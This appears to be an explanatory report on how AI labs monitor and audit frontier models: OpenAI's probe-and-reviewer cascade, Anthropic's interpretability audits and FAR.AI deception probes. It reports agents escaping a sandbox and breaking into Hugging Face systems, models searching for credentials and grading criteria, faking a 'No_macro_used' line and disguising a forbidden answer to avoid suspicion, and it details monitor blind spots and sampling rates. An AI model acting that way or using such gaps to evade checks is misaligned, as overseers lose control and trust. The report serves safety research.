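In July 2026, agents running on an internal OpenAI research model escaped from their sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from the internet, during a cybersecurity evaluation. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors for that evaluation, according to Diario TI. It later expanded the monitoring considerably and described the new system on 29 October in *How we detect frontier model misalignment*. OpenAI appears to be the only frontier laboratory that has publicly described using activation probes to monitor its own agents.

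The system is a cascade with four layers:

| Layer | Evidence it uses | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Activation probes | The model's activations | Flag possible misbehaviour, at the price of many false alarms |
| 1. Model-based reviewer | The agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and use of tools | Look for deception, unauthorised actions and manipulation of evaluations |
| 2. Investigative agent | All of the agent's available transcripts | Reconstruct what happened, if necessary by running code in isolation |
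| 3. Automated investigation, for sensitive work | Network logs, other system records and past incidents | Compare the transcript with outside evidence and decide whether to alert a person |

The later layers are needed because the same action can be fine in one setting and alarming in another. An agent that scans a server for weaknesses may be doing its assigned task in a security evaluation. According to NDTV Profit, the investigative agent can look up the purpose of the evaluation and read transcripts from before the monitored agent last summarised its work. OpenAI runs two kinds of investigator. Security investigators look for events that someone may have to stop, such as a sandbox escape, while alignment investigators look for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger.

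High-priority alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some critical alerts automatically pause the agent's work, so the monitor is a live system. The probes are a live part of it because their scores determine most of what the reviewer reads from the traffic they screen.

When a monitor flags a training example, OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the example in the training data. It does so because a model that earns less reward whenever its chain of thought reveals misconduct may learn to hide the misconduct instead of stopping, which the company has observed in agents. However, the misconduct can then continue to earn reward until someone fixes the task or stops the run.

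A modified version of the monitor covers some customers' use of OpenAI's most capable models. It can pause a conversation, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams, but it doesn't routinely pass cases to OpenAI's staff. Neither NDTV Profit nor Diario TI reports whether this version includes probes.

### What a random 5% can measure

The random 5% of cleared traffic that OpenAI also sends to the reviewer lets the company estimate how much the probes miss. If the reviewer samples a share $p$ of the cleared traffic and the later layers confirm $k$ cases of misbehaviour in it, the estimate is

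$$\text{cases missed} \approx \frac{k}{p}$$

Suppose the probes clear 1 million agent sessions in a month. The reviewer reads a sample of 50,000, and the later layers confirm three cases of misbehaviour. Each sampled session represents 20 cleared sessions, so the probes missed about 60 cases. If the sessions they flagged contained 240 confirmed cases, the probes caught 240 out of about 300, or about 80%.

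This estimate is rough because it rests on three cases. The usual 95% interval for a count of three gives a range of about 12 to 175 missed cases, or a miss rate between 5% and 42% for the probes. Finding no cases would be only partly reassuring. If the probes had missed 58 cases, a 5% sample would still contain none of them about one time in twenty ($0.95^{58} \approx 0.05$). OpenAI would need a long period of sampling, or frequent misbehaviour, to get a precise figure.

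The sample also can't reveal misbehaviour that the later layers fail to recognise. Suppose a model deceives its user and nothing in the conversation, the chain of thought or the tool use shows it. The reviewer will probably clear the case, whether the probes flagged it or missed it and it landed in the sample. OpenAI will then count a miss as a correct verdict, and may count a correct detection as a false alarm.

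The best reason to use probes against misalignment may be that they might detect something the text doesn't show. That second mistake would waste this advantage. Anthropic's weapons system reduces the problem by adding the probe's score to the classifier's before it decides. The press accounts of OpenAI's system don't mention combining scores in this way. If the scores aren't combined, the probes mainly save computing, because a case is dropped when every later layer classifies it as harmless, however strongly the probes flagged it.

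The random sample limits that saving as well. If the probes flag a share $f$ of the traffic, the reviewer reads

$$f + 0.05\,(1 - f)$$

of it. For $f = 2\%$, this comes to 6.9%, and most of what the reviewer reads is the random sample. Even a probe that flagged almost nothing would leave the reviewer with 5% of the traffic, so the probes can't reduce the reviewer's work more than twentyfold. This seems a reasonable price while OpenAI is still finding out whether they catch unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

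### Which traffic goes through the probes?

Diario TI reports that for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model at the time of the post, the company monitors every reinforcement-learning run, every evaluation and every environment where the model can use tools. It also monitors all internal traffic to Codex, its coding agent, and most work by somewhat less capable models.

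According to NDTV Profit, frontier reinforcement-learning runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes because of their "sensitivity" and go directly to the model-based reviewer. The reviewer checks this traffic at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is also moving towards checking it at least every 30 minutes.

The only source for this exemption seems to be NDTV Profit's paraphrase of OpenAI's post. Business Today's shorter account doesn't mention it, and neither does Diario TI's, which is more detailed in most respects. The exemption is plausible, because a company would have good reason to use its more thorough check on the traffic it worries about most.

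The stated reason is also ambiguous. It could mean that the probes miss too much for such risky traffic, since in statistics a detector's sensitivity is the share of real cases it catches. It could also mean that the probes flag too much, since in everyday language a sensitive alarm goes off easily. Agents in training try many shortcuts, and if the probes flagged 60% of that traffic, the reviewer would still have to read 62% of it, leaving little reason to run the probes first. Either way, OpenAI relies on a text-reading model where probes would save the most computing or where a missed case could do the most damage.

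If NDTV Profit describes the exemption correctly, the probes mainly screen evaluations and internal work with tools other than Codex. They also would not contribute to OpenAI's most urgent alerts, because Diario TI reports that only alerts from frontier training can wake a responder at night. Alerts from other traffic reach people during working hours, except that OpenAI has switched off alerts for internal Codex traffic.

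### The September catch and the Hugging Face replay

Because of the exemption, the probes may have played no part in OpenAI's best-known success, the September alert that led it to pause reinforcement learning on its frontier models. Business Today reports that the model had reached the internet from its training run by exploiting a fault in the set-up of DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses. If this was a frontier reinforcement-learning run, which the pause suggests, its traffic never went through the probes, and the alert is good evidence that the later layers work but no evidence that the probes do.

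The same reasoning applies to training decisions more generally. In *How we measure alignment*, published in December, OpenAI says it tracks misalignment flags during reinforcement learning and uses them to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. But the post doesn't mention probes, and under the reported exemption the flags from frontier runs would come from models that read text.

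OpenAI also replayed the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident through its new monitors. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the break-in. Here the probes could in principle have contributed to the alert, because the incident took place during an evaluation and NDTV Profit doesn't list evaluations among the exempt traffic.

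It is doubtful that they did, partly because OpenAI earlier credited a different method. In its report on the break-in, quoted by Henry, the company claims that its "currently deployed CoT monitoring system" would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. CoT stands for chain of thought, so this system monitors the agents' written reasoning. The October replay gives a similar amount of warning and may be a newer version of the same test.

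To run a probe on a past incident, engineers also need either the saved activations or the original model, which can recompute them from the transcripts. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with Redwood Research, another safety organisation. According to Henry, METR reported that it could not query the main model involved and that OpenAI had told it the company's own researchers had no access to the model either. OpenAI may have regained access by October, or it may have kept the activations. Otherwise, it could only have run the transcripts through a different model, and a probe would then have measured how that model responds to reading about the break-in.

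Even if the probes did run, the alert wouldn't show that they had flagged anything. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack. If the probes had cleared all of their activity and the system had sampled each of 100 suspicious sessions independently, the chance that at least one landed in the random 5% would be $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%. With ten sessions, it would be 40%. A large, noisy incident would therefore probably reach the reviewer whether or not the probes worked, although the calculation is weaker evidence of how quickly it would get there.

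No press account identifies which layer raised the alert in the replay, and Diario TI notes that OpenAI has published no independent check of the result. METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring over three weeks in July and August, but they examined the version in place up to 21 July, before the expansion. OpenAI's own tests use recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. According to Diario TI, monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than monitors based on two other GPT-5.6 models, partly because OpenAI had tuned the instructions for Sol. That comparison concerns the language models in the later layers, and OpenAI published no detection rates for any layer.

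The doubt about the earlier research also applies to these tests. A synthetic transcript can contain convincing misbehaviour, but the model whose activations the probe reads didn't decide to do any of it. A model's activations may differ between processing someone else's misconduct and misbehaving itself. A reviewer that only reads text doesn't have this problem, because the words are the same in both cases.

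OpenAI's broader safety policy also emphasises text and actions. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now monitors all internal deployments that use tools. It defines a model's "monitorability" as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from its reasoning and actions. By this definition, a model that intends to cheat is more monitorable if it writes that intention in its chain of thought. The definition doesn't include what a probe could find in the model's activations.

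### Anthropic's and Google's own agents

Anthropic and Google both have teams that can build probes for live traffic, so they could probably adapt the method to their own agents, but neither appears to have disclosed doing so. Diario TI (2026) compared what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published by 30 October 2026. It mentions activation probes only at OpenAI and says all three companies depend heavily on reading the chain of thought.

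Google DeepMind published a plan in June for treating its agents as possible insider threats. An internal prototype reviewed about a million coding-agent tasks after the fact, and the company used it as the basis for a live monitor of its Gemini Spark agent. Most of the events the prototype flagged were misunderstandings or excessive zeal, with no sign that the agent was working against its users. This makes it difficult to train a deception probe on real traffic, because even a large collection of flagged events may contain few examples of deception.

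Anthropic's August risk report describes monitors that read transcripts of internal use afterwards. The monitors are weaker models than the ones they check. A separate monitor searches the training data for reward hacking, and Anthropic says it doesn't train its models against that monitor. Diario TI reports that METR, which reviewed the report in October, considered the risk low mainly because the models' abilities are still limited, and less because of the safeguards.

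Anthropic reviews only a random 0.2% of some of its traffic, so a single incident there has a 1 in 500 chance of review. This traffic included the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Incidents can also go undiscovered for months. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and the company discovered it on 28 September. An activation probe could screen all of the traffic that is now only sampled, using very little computing. Even a probe that missed half of the serious cases would direct reviewers to far more of them than a 0.2% sample does, provided that it didn't raise more false alarms than they could check.

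## Have interpretability tools entered the audits done before a model's release?

Anthropic has used interpretability tools in its pre-release audits since at least Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and its system cards are the fullest public record of what these tools find. Six months earlier, the company had tested the tools on a model it had deliberately trained to have a problem.

### The auditing game

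In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published an "auditing game", a blind test of whether investigators could find a hidden objective in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model's training included synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the automated graders that score a model's answers during training. According to the documents, all reward models share 52 biases, such as favouring recipes that include chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why. The model also acted on biases that this stage had left out, so it had apparently learned a general aim of pleasing reward models.

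Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing answers, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

This result doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, because the successful teams had the training data as well as the activations. Later work suggests that the data mattered a great deal. When Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic gave the same task to AI agents, the agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the target's own training data, but failed with one whose training data lacked the documents about the Oxford study. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and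 colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that the autoencoder mainly served as a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. A laboratory could still use an autoencoder this way, since it has its own training data, but the method would help much less against an objective that no document describes.

### Steering against evaluation awareness

To find out what the later stages of training had changed inside Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers ran versions from different points in training on the same prompts and looked for sparse autoencoder latents that had become more or less active, a method called model diffing. Anthropic later wrote in the Opus 4.6 system card that this revealed "a dramatic increase in evaluation awareness" on alignment tests. This was a problem because a model that behaves better in tests may only have become better at recognising them.

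Researchers can use steering to check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. They find the model's internal representation of being tested, suppress it, rerun the test and compare the behaviour. In Sonnet 4.5, suppressing it made some kinds of misbehaviour more common. Anthropic released the model and disclosed the result.

The Opus 4.6 card gives the procedure in more detail. To find the representation, the researchers ran the model on pairs of prompts that differed mainly in whether they described a test. In one pair, the assistant was either "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" or simply having a conversation with a user. Subtracting the activations gives a direction, much as in the sleeper-agent probe:

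$$v = x_{\text{test}} - x_{\text{conversation}}, \qquad x' = x - \alpha\,v$$

Here $x$ is the vector of activations at a token, $x'$ is the vector after steering, and $\alpha$ is the strength. The researchers steered the model at every layer, and scaled the directions so that a strength of 1 matched the average length of the activation vectors in the middle of the model. They used a strength of 0.1, which was roughly the highest that didn't produce strange output.

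Suppose a model has three activations, and their values on the two prompts differ by $(0.8, 0, -0.6)$, which has length 1. If the average length of the activations is 2, a strength of 0.1 means subtracting 0.2 times this direction. A token with activations $(1.5, 0.4, 1.2)$ then becomes $(1.34, 0.4, 1.32)$, and its score along the direction falls from 0.48 to 0.28, so the representation is weaker but still present.

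Steering the activations in any direction might change behaviour, so the researchers also steered with unrelated directions as a control, such as the difference between a train arriving at a station and leaving it.

The researchers tried four directions related to testing or fiction. Only the one contrasting a test with a conversation had a clear effect in the automated audits, in which one model probes another across many scenarios. Suppressing it made Opus 4.6 moderately more likely to misbehave, mainly by cooperating with harmful instructions from a user or in the system prompt. The steered model misbehaved more than Opus 4.5 did without steering, but less than Sonnet 4.5. Misbehaviour stayed near zero in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, and so did deception of users and flattery. Scores on biology questions didn't change significantly, so the researchers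 found no sign that the model was hiding its abilities.

Anthropic offers two explanations for the increase in misuse. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with harmful requests in real use than the tests suggest. Alternatively, the model may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test. It would then do the same with a real attacker, so suppressing evaluation awareness would have removed a safeguard that is still present in real conversations. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The near-zero results are also less reassuring than they look, because another tool still found frequent signs of evaluation awareness on the blackmail test after steering.

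A later experiment on Mythos Preview shows how hard steering results can be to interpret. An early version of the model had searched a computer's memory for login credentials it hadn't been given. When Anthropic suppressed a latent for unsafe and risky code, the model stopped searching for credentials and pursued the task by ordinary means. Strengthening the same latent also reduced the searching, but because the model flagged the task as unsafe and refused it. A researcher who had tried only one of these changes could have misunderstood what the latent does.

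Interpretability also helped explain stranger faults in Opus 4.6. While working on a geometry problem, the model repeatedly calculated the correct answer, 24, and then wrote 48, which training had mistakenly rewarded. The researchers used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each latent contributes to an output, and traced the wrong answer to a latent for saying "48". This latent was already active while the model was reading the question, so the model had evidently memorised the answer.

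Anthropic also repeated the model diffing and found nothing particularly concerning this time. It concluded that none of the increases in misbehaviour it had found in Opus 4.6, by any method, were serious enough to affect its deployment assessment.

### Sparse autoencoders on Mythos Preview's training

Two months later, Anthropic used sparse autoencoders on a larger scale to search the training transcripts of Claude Mythos Preview for misconduct. The researchers listed concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking, and found latents that matched them. They periodically sampled transcripts and recorded each latent's highest activation in each one. The system flagged a transcript if this value was in the top 1% relative to a reference set.

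For each latent, this threshold flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts. If there were 30 independent latents, at least one would flag about 26% of ordinary transcripts ($1 - 0.99^{30}$). Many flags are also uninteresting, such as when a deception latent responds to a short story about a liar. A Claude-based system therefore grouped the flagged transcripts and filtered out the harmless groups, and people read the most worrying ones.

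In one flagged transcript, the model searched the file system for the criteria for its score and found them. A latent for strategic manipulation was active during the search. In another, the model was asked to delete files but had no deletion tool because of a bug, so it emptied the files instead. A latent for guilt over moral wrongdoing was active as it considered this workaround. The workaround completed the task, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it might teach the model to ignore restrictions more generally.

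Anthropic reports that it sometimes mitigated training problems that this search uncovered. This is the clearest case in the cards of a sparse autoencoder affecting a frontier model before release. The card doesn't identify the mitigated problems, so it's hard to judge how much the search affected the finished model. Anthropic never rewarded or penalised the model based on the latents themselves, a precaution similar to OpenAI's policy of not changing rewards when its monitor flags an example.

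The researchers also studied destructive actions, such as deleting files that a user hadn't asked the model to delete. They took real transcripts from Anthropic's own coding work, cut them off just before the destructive step, and had the model continue while they steered it. Steering towards calm and relaxation made the model deliberate less and take destructive actions more often. Steering towards frustration, paranoia or traits such as caution had the opposite effect.

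The researchers struggled to link changes in behaviour from training to particular representations. In some cases, they got further in finding causes by searching the training data for key phrases and commands from the bad behaviour, which doesn't require the model's activations. The search turned up examples that had rewarded something very similar.

In rare cases, early versions of Mythos Preview also tried to hide what they had done. One found the answer to its task in a database it had been told not to consult, then submitted that answer with a widened margin of error to avoid looking suspicious. Latents for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active as it did so. But the model had also written out its reasoning about the margin, so the latents mainly supported what a careful reader could already see. They were more useful earlier in the transcript. None of the worrying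 latents was active when the model wrote the database query that exposed the answer, which suggests that it found the answer by accident.

### Turning activations into text

During the Opus 4.6 audit, Anthropic also used a tool that describes an activation in ordinary sentences rather than with labelled latents. The company first called it an activation oracle and published the full method in May 2026 under the name natural language autoencoder.

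It consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under investigation. The verbaliser takes the list of activations at one token and writes a few paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the original list. The rebuilding error trains them both:

$$\text{error} = \lVert x - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(x)$$

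AV is the verbaliser, AR is the reconstructor, and $z$ is the text the verbaliser writes. The reconstructor learns by gradient descent on the error. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, because gradients can't pass back through a choice of words. If one description of an activation leads to an error of 0.3 and another to an error of 0.5, training makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions like the first.

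Untrained copies write nonsense when they receive an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore started by training both on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each token. They also penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from normal language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the share of variation explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average error of the reconstruction}}{\text{average error of always guessing the mean activation}}$$

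Reconstructions are scored by the share of the error from guessing the mean that they remove. If guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives 3, the share is 0.7. Systems trained on summaries alone reached about 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The method helped researchers investigate why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the user had mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced vodka with champagne. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred from slight cues that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its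 original language, and they found some.

In a more worrying case from the Mythos Preview audit, the task prohibited macros, but the model used one and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its program. Its visible reasoning didn't mention a grader, but the descriptions did. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* quotes one that calls the line a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". Anyone who read the program could see the false line, but the descriptions added a likely reason for it.

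### How often did Claude recognise a test without mentioning it?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the method to Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. From each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens in the model's responses and had the verbaliser describe each one. A grader checked the descriptions for references to a test. A transcript counted as evaluation-aware if at least one of its 50 descriptions contained such a reference.

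By this measure, evaluation awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested, and stated awareness exceeded 5% only on the blackmail evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, gives 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems. The figure was below 1% on real conversations from users who had agreed to let their data be used.

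The 5% threshold should be treated with some caution. The researchers chose it because the method had flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, or 4%. With so few sessions, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 14%. Small errors also add up, because a transcript counts if any of its 50 descriptions mentions a test. If one description in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, independently of the others, the method would flag about 5% of transcripts. However, both flagged coding sessions were conversations about designing evaluations, so the descriptions weren't simply wrong. Results such as 16% and 26% are also well above the rate on real conversations.

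More than half of the evaluations measured capabilities, so the result doesn't mean that ten safety tests failed. There is no obvious reason why recognising a programming benchmark would make a model behave better. Recognition is a more serious problem when the test is whether the model will delete someone's files.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a similar measure on its automated audits. It excluded scenarios that openly mentioned a test or monitoring, and looked at the token just before each of the model's turns. About 7.6% of turns showed evaluation awareness, mostly unstated, 83.0% showed none, and the rest were unclear. In internal coding sessions, the rate was 7 in about 2,700 turns. Unstated awareness was most common in scenarios about shutdown, high-stakes autonomy or the discovery of wrongdoing, but the model's alignment scores weren't obviously different there. The coding sessions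 are a weak comparison because few involve anything as dramatic, and the model might also mistake a real threat of shutdown for a test.

### How can anyone tell whether a description is true?

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. The two models could in principle develop a private code that only the reconstructor can decode. They could also produce a good reconstruction with a description that is correct about the general subject but otherwise made up.

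Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions contained a private code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

A bigger problem is that the descriptions can contain invented details. Many make claims about the text the model was reading, which researchers can check against that text. According to The Decoder, claims about general topics were right about 64% of the time, but specific quotations or numbers only 24% of the time. For instance, the verbaliser might name a chronicle that a passage on Korean royal records never mentions. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more often true. Deleting a true claim from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false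 one, but this effect was too noisy to determine whether an individual claim was true.

These checks only cover claims about the text. A claim that the model suspects a trap is about its internal state, which nobody can check directly. The researchers therefore rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real use, which should have made the model less suspicious, and tested whether their measure of evaluation awareness fell. For example, they turned a multiple-choice chemistry problem into a casual message from somebody who had just run the experiment. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

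They also steered the model towards and away from evaluation awareness, and the measure changed as expected on all six evaluations they tried. This is weaker support than the rewritten prompts provide, because steering adds the direction for "test" to the same activations that the verbaliser reads. The verbaliser may have detected only what the researchers had added.

Another check is to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. In one experiment, researchers told Opus 4.6 in the system prompt that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference. This made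 the model give odd numbers more often, and it had a stronger effect than steering with a random direction. The edit didn't mention odd numbers or add an instruction, so it probably changed how the model represented the reward.

Researchers can also compare the description with the results of a different tool. In one test, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator. They referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch but hadn't planned to deceive. An attribution graph confirmed that the model had already computed the answer and relied on it more than on the calculator's result, but it didn't directly test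 whether the model had planned to deceive.

Asking the model whether it thinks it is being tested would be easier, but the question might give the model the idea, and a deceptive model might lie. The verbaliser sees only one activation at a time and isn't asked this question. Still, it is a copy of a capable language model, so it might infer from an activation about an unlikely blackmail plot that the plot is a test, even if the original model hadn't. The researchers think the verbaliser is less likely to introduce the idea than a direct question is, but they call this speculation.

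On this evidence, the method is good at suggesting hypotheses, and its measure of evaluation awareness is much more useful for comparing tests than as an absolute percentage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a score of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

### The auditing game without the training data

The researchers then returned to the auditing game without the advantage that had helped the earlier teams. They trained a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on general text that didn't include the Oxford documents. An investigator agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the common cause of the target's odd habits.

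According to Anthropic, agents without the training data succeeded in 12–15% of attempts when they had the natural language autoencoder, and in less than 3% with other tools. The sparse autoencoder identified individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them. In a typical success, the agent triggered one of the habits and read a description of it as a known bias of reward models.

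A 12% success rate is more useful than it sounds because a laboratory can run an agent many times. If attempts were independent, ten would produce at least one success about 72% of the time. However, an auditor of a real model would also have to recognise a correct report among mostly wrong ones.

The test was also easier than a real audit because earlier research had located a latent for reward-model bias at a particular layer, and the researchers trained their tools on activations from that layer. At a later layer, the natural language autoencoder's output mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor looking for an unknown objective wouldn't know which layer to choose.

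The researchers had also changed the scoring rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, after finding that the earlier rules undervalued it. The change was reasonable, but it favours tools that produce such evidence. When the agents could search only the early training data, they often found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and the natural language autoencoder didn't help.

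The method will probably stay out of live monitoring for now because it takes too much compute. Each description can be nearly 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 2,000-token answer could take up to a million tokens of output. Anthropic considers the method impractical even for large-scale monitoring during training.

### Which findings affected a release?

Anthropic's cards contain many interpretability findings, but most of them accompanied a release and didn't alter it:

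| Model | Question | Tool | Finding | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | What did training change? | Sparse autoencoder latents | Much stronger evaluation awareness | Release, with the result disclosed |
| Opus 4.6 | Does good behaviour depend on recognising a test? | Steering | Somewhat more cooperation with misuse | No effect on the deployment assessment |
| Opus 4.6, early versions | Why does it switch languages? | Natural language autoencoder | A fixation on the user's supposed first language | Discovery of faulty training data |
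| Mythos Preview | Does it misbehave in training? | Sparse autoencoder latents | Searches for grading criteria and ways around restrictions | Fixes to some training problems |
| Mythos 5 | Does it represent reckless actions as wrong? | Interpretability analyses | Yes, while taking them | Release to restricted users, and generally as Fable 5 |

The two findings that had a practical result were both made during training, when developers can still fix a dataset or a faulty task. Once a model is ready for release, a finding has to be alarming enough to justify a delay if it is to have an effect, and none of these findings was. Anthropic did withhold Mythos Preview from general release, but because of cyber abilities found through ordinary testing.

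Claude Opus 4.7 was released nine days after Mythos Preview, and its system card repeated the same kinds of analysis as a matter of routine. Steering the model to suppress its evaluation awareness reportedly increased deception more than in any earlier model. Anthropic called this moderately concerning and released the model. That may have been right, since customers don't use the steered model. But Anthropic hadn't said in advance how large an increase would be too much, so outsiders can't tell what result would have stopped the release.

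In its card for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic based its risk assessment partly on a comparison with Fable 5, which it had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying alignment properties. Anthropic later raised its estimate of alignment risk from very low to low. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it attributes the change to greater uncertainty after its models' conduct in cybersecurity evaluations came to light. Real incidents therefore changed the official assessment, which a year of findings from activations had apparently not done.

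### OpenAI's persona latents

OpenAI's best-known work of this kind, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (June 2025), examines how a model fine-tuned on bad answers in one narrow area, such as insecure code or wrong health advice, can start to misbehave on unrelated subjects. The researchers compared the activity of sparse autoencoder latents in GPT-4o before and after such training. One latent that had become more active responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, and they called it a "toxic persona" latent.

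Steering a normal model towards this latent made it misbehave, and steering a misaligned model away from it improved its behaviour. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples also largely restored good behaviour. The most useful result for an auditor was that the latent could become more active before ordinary tests showed any misalignment, so it might serve as an early warning during training, at least for this kind of problem.

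That method needs two versions of a model, one of which behaves well. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described latent attribution, which works on a single model. It estimates how much each latent contributes to a particular answer, roughly as

$$\text{effect}_i \approx z_i\,(d_i \cdot g)$$

where $z_i$ is the latent's activity, $d_i$ is its direction, and $g$ shows how a small change in the activations would change the log-probability of the answer. If a latent has an activity of 2 and $d_i \cdot g$ is 0.3, the effect is 0.6, and removing the latent would make the answer about 45% less likely. An auditor can compare these effects for a good and a bad answer to the same prompt, and then steer with the latents that differ most to check whether they really control the behaviour.

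Both studies are research results. In the persona study, the researchers induced the misalignment themselves, so the early warning and the repair do not show that OpenAI has changed a release because of a latent. Google does not appear to have published a series of activation-based audits comparable to Anthropic's.

### Amodei's goal for 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the company a goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He imagined something like a brain scan that could reveal a model's tendency to lie or seek power, and wanted it to become a regular part of testing the most capable models.

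Interpretability became a regular part of Anthropic's testing within about a year, but reliable detection is much further off. The tools have found real problems, but nobody knows how many they missed, so the system cards can't provide a detection rate. Researchers can measure one in the auditing game because they know what they planted. Without the training data, the best tool found the cause in at most 15% of attempts, and that test covered only one small model with one hidden objective. To show that it had met the goal of reliable detection, Anthropic would have to plant many different problems in models closer to its best, including some that no document describes, and have auditors look for them without knowing which layer to examine.

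## Do these tools catch what reading a model's text misses?

A careful reader of the transcripts could have noticed much of what Anthropic's auditors found in activations. A laboratory that already uses language models to read transcripts therefore needs a reason to read activations as well. Reading activations might detect the same misconduct with less computing, or it might reveal misconduct that the text doesn't show.

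There is already a good case that probes make detection cheaper, since Google's probes nearly matched prompted Gemini models at a tiny fraction of the cost. But anyone can spot a request for attack code by reading the prompt, so results like these can't show that activations reveal anything the text doesn't.

Researchers can test whether a probe saves money by comparing its errors and cost with those of a good text monitor on the same cases. It is harder to show that a probe detects something that reading the text would miss, because a model computes its activations from text. A probe that flags a suspicious conversation may only be detecting what is written in it.

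The cleanest test uses cases where the text is the same but the correct verdict differs. Suppose two models both write "I have no hidden goal", and only one of them is lying. A monitor that sees only this sentence has to give both models the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. A probe that does reliably better must be using information that isn't in the sentence. The comparison also depends on how much text the monitor gets, since a probe might outperform a monitor that reads only an agent's actions but do worse than one that also reads the agent's chain of thought.

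### Probes for sabotage and unstated deception

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested both claims in *Telling FIBS* (October 2026). They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the assistant knowingly says something false. In nearly all of these, the transcript alone determines the label. For example, the assistant gives a deceptive answer, the user asks "Did you answer accurately?", and the assistant replies "Yes". These labels don't depend on which model reads the transcript, so the researchers could use the same data for every model they probed.

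The researchers compared four probe designs, from averaged linear probes to a small transformer that reads activations across many tokens and six layers. They tested the probes on three large open-weight models, Qwen3.5-397B, Nemotron-3 Ultra and Kimi K3, acting as agents in two simulated environments, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. Each agent had an ordinary task, and in some runs the researchers also told it to carry out a hidden side task.

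After each tool call, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They filled in the reply themselves, once as "No" and once as "Yes", and compared the probe's scores. If the probe gives 0.8 to "No" and 0.3 to "Yes", the difference of 0.5 suggests that "No" would be a lie. Taking the difference removes the effect of anything that makes the conversation look suspicious regardless of the reply.

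The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 in SHADE-Arena and 0.980 in BashArena, while the strongest text monitors reached 0.977 and 0.976. The gap was wider when each detector was set to flag only 1% of innocent steps. At that threshold, the best probe on the Qwen agent caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began than a Kimi K3 text monitor did. The probes also cost orders of magnitude less to run.

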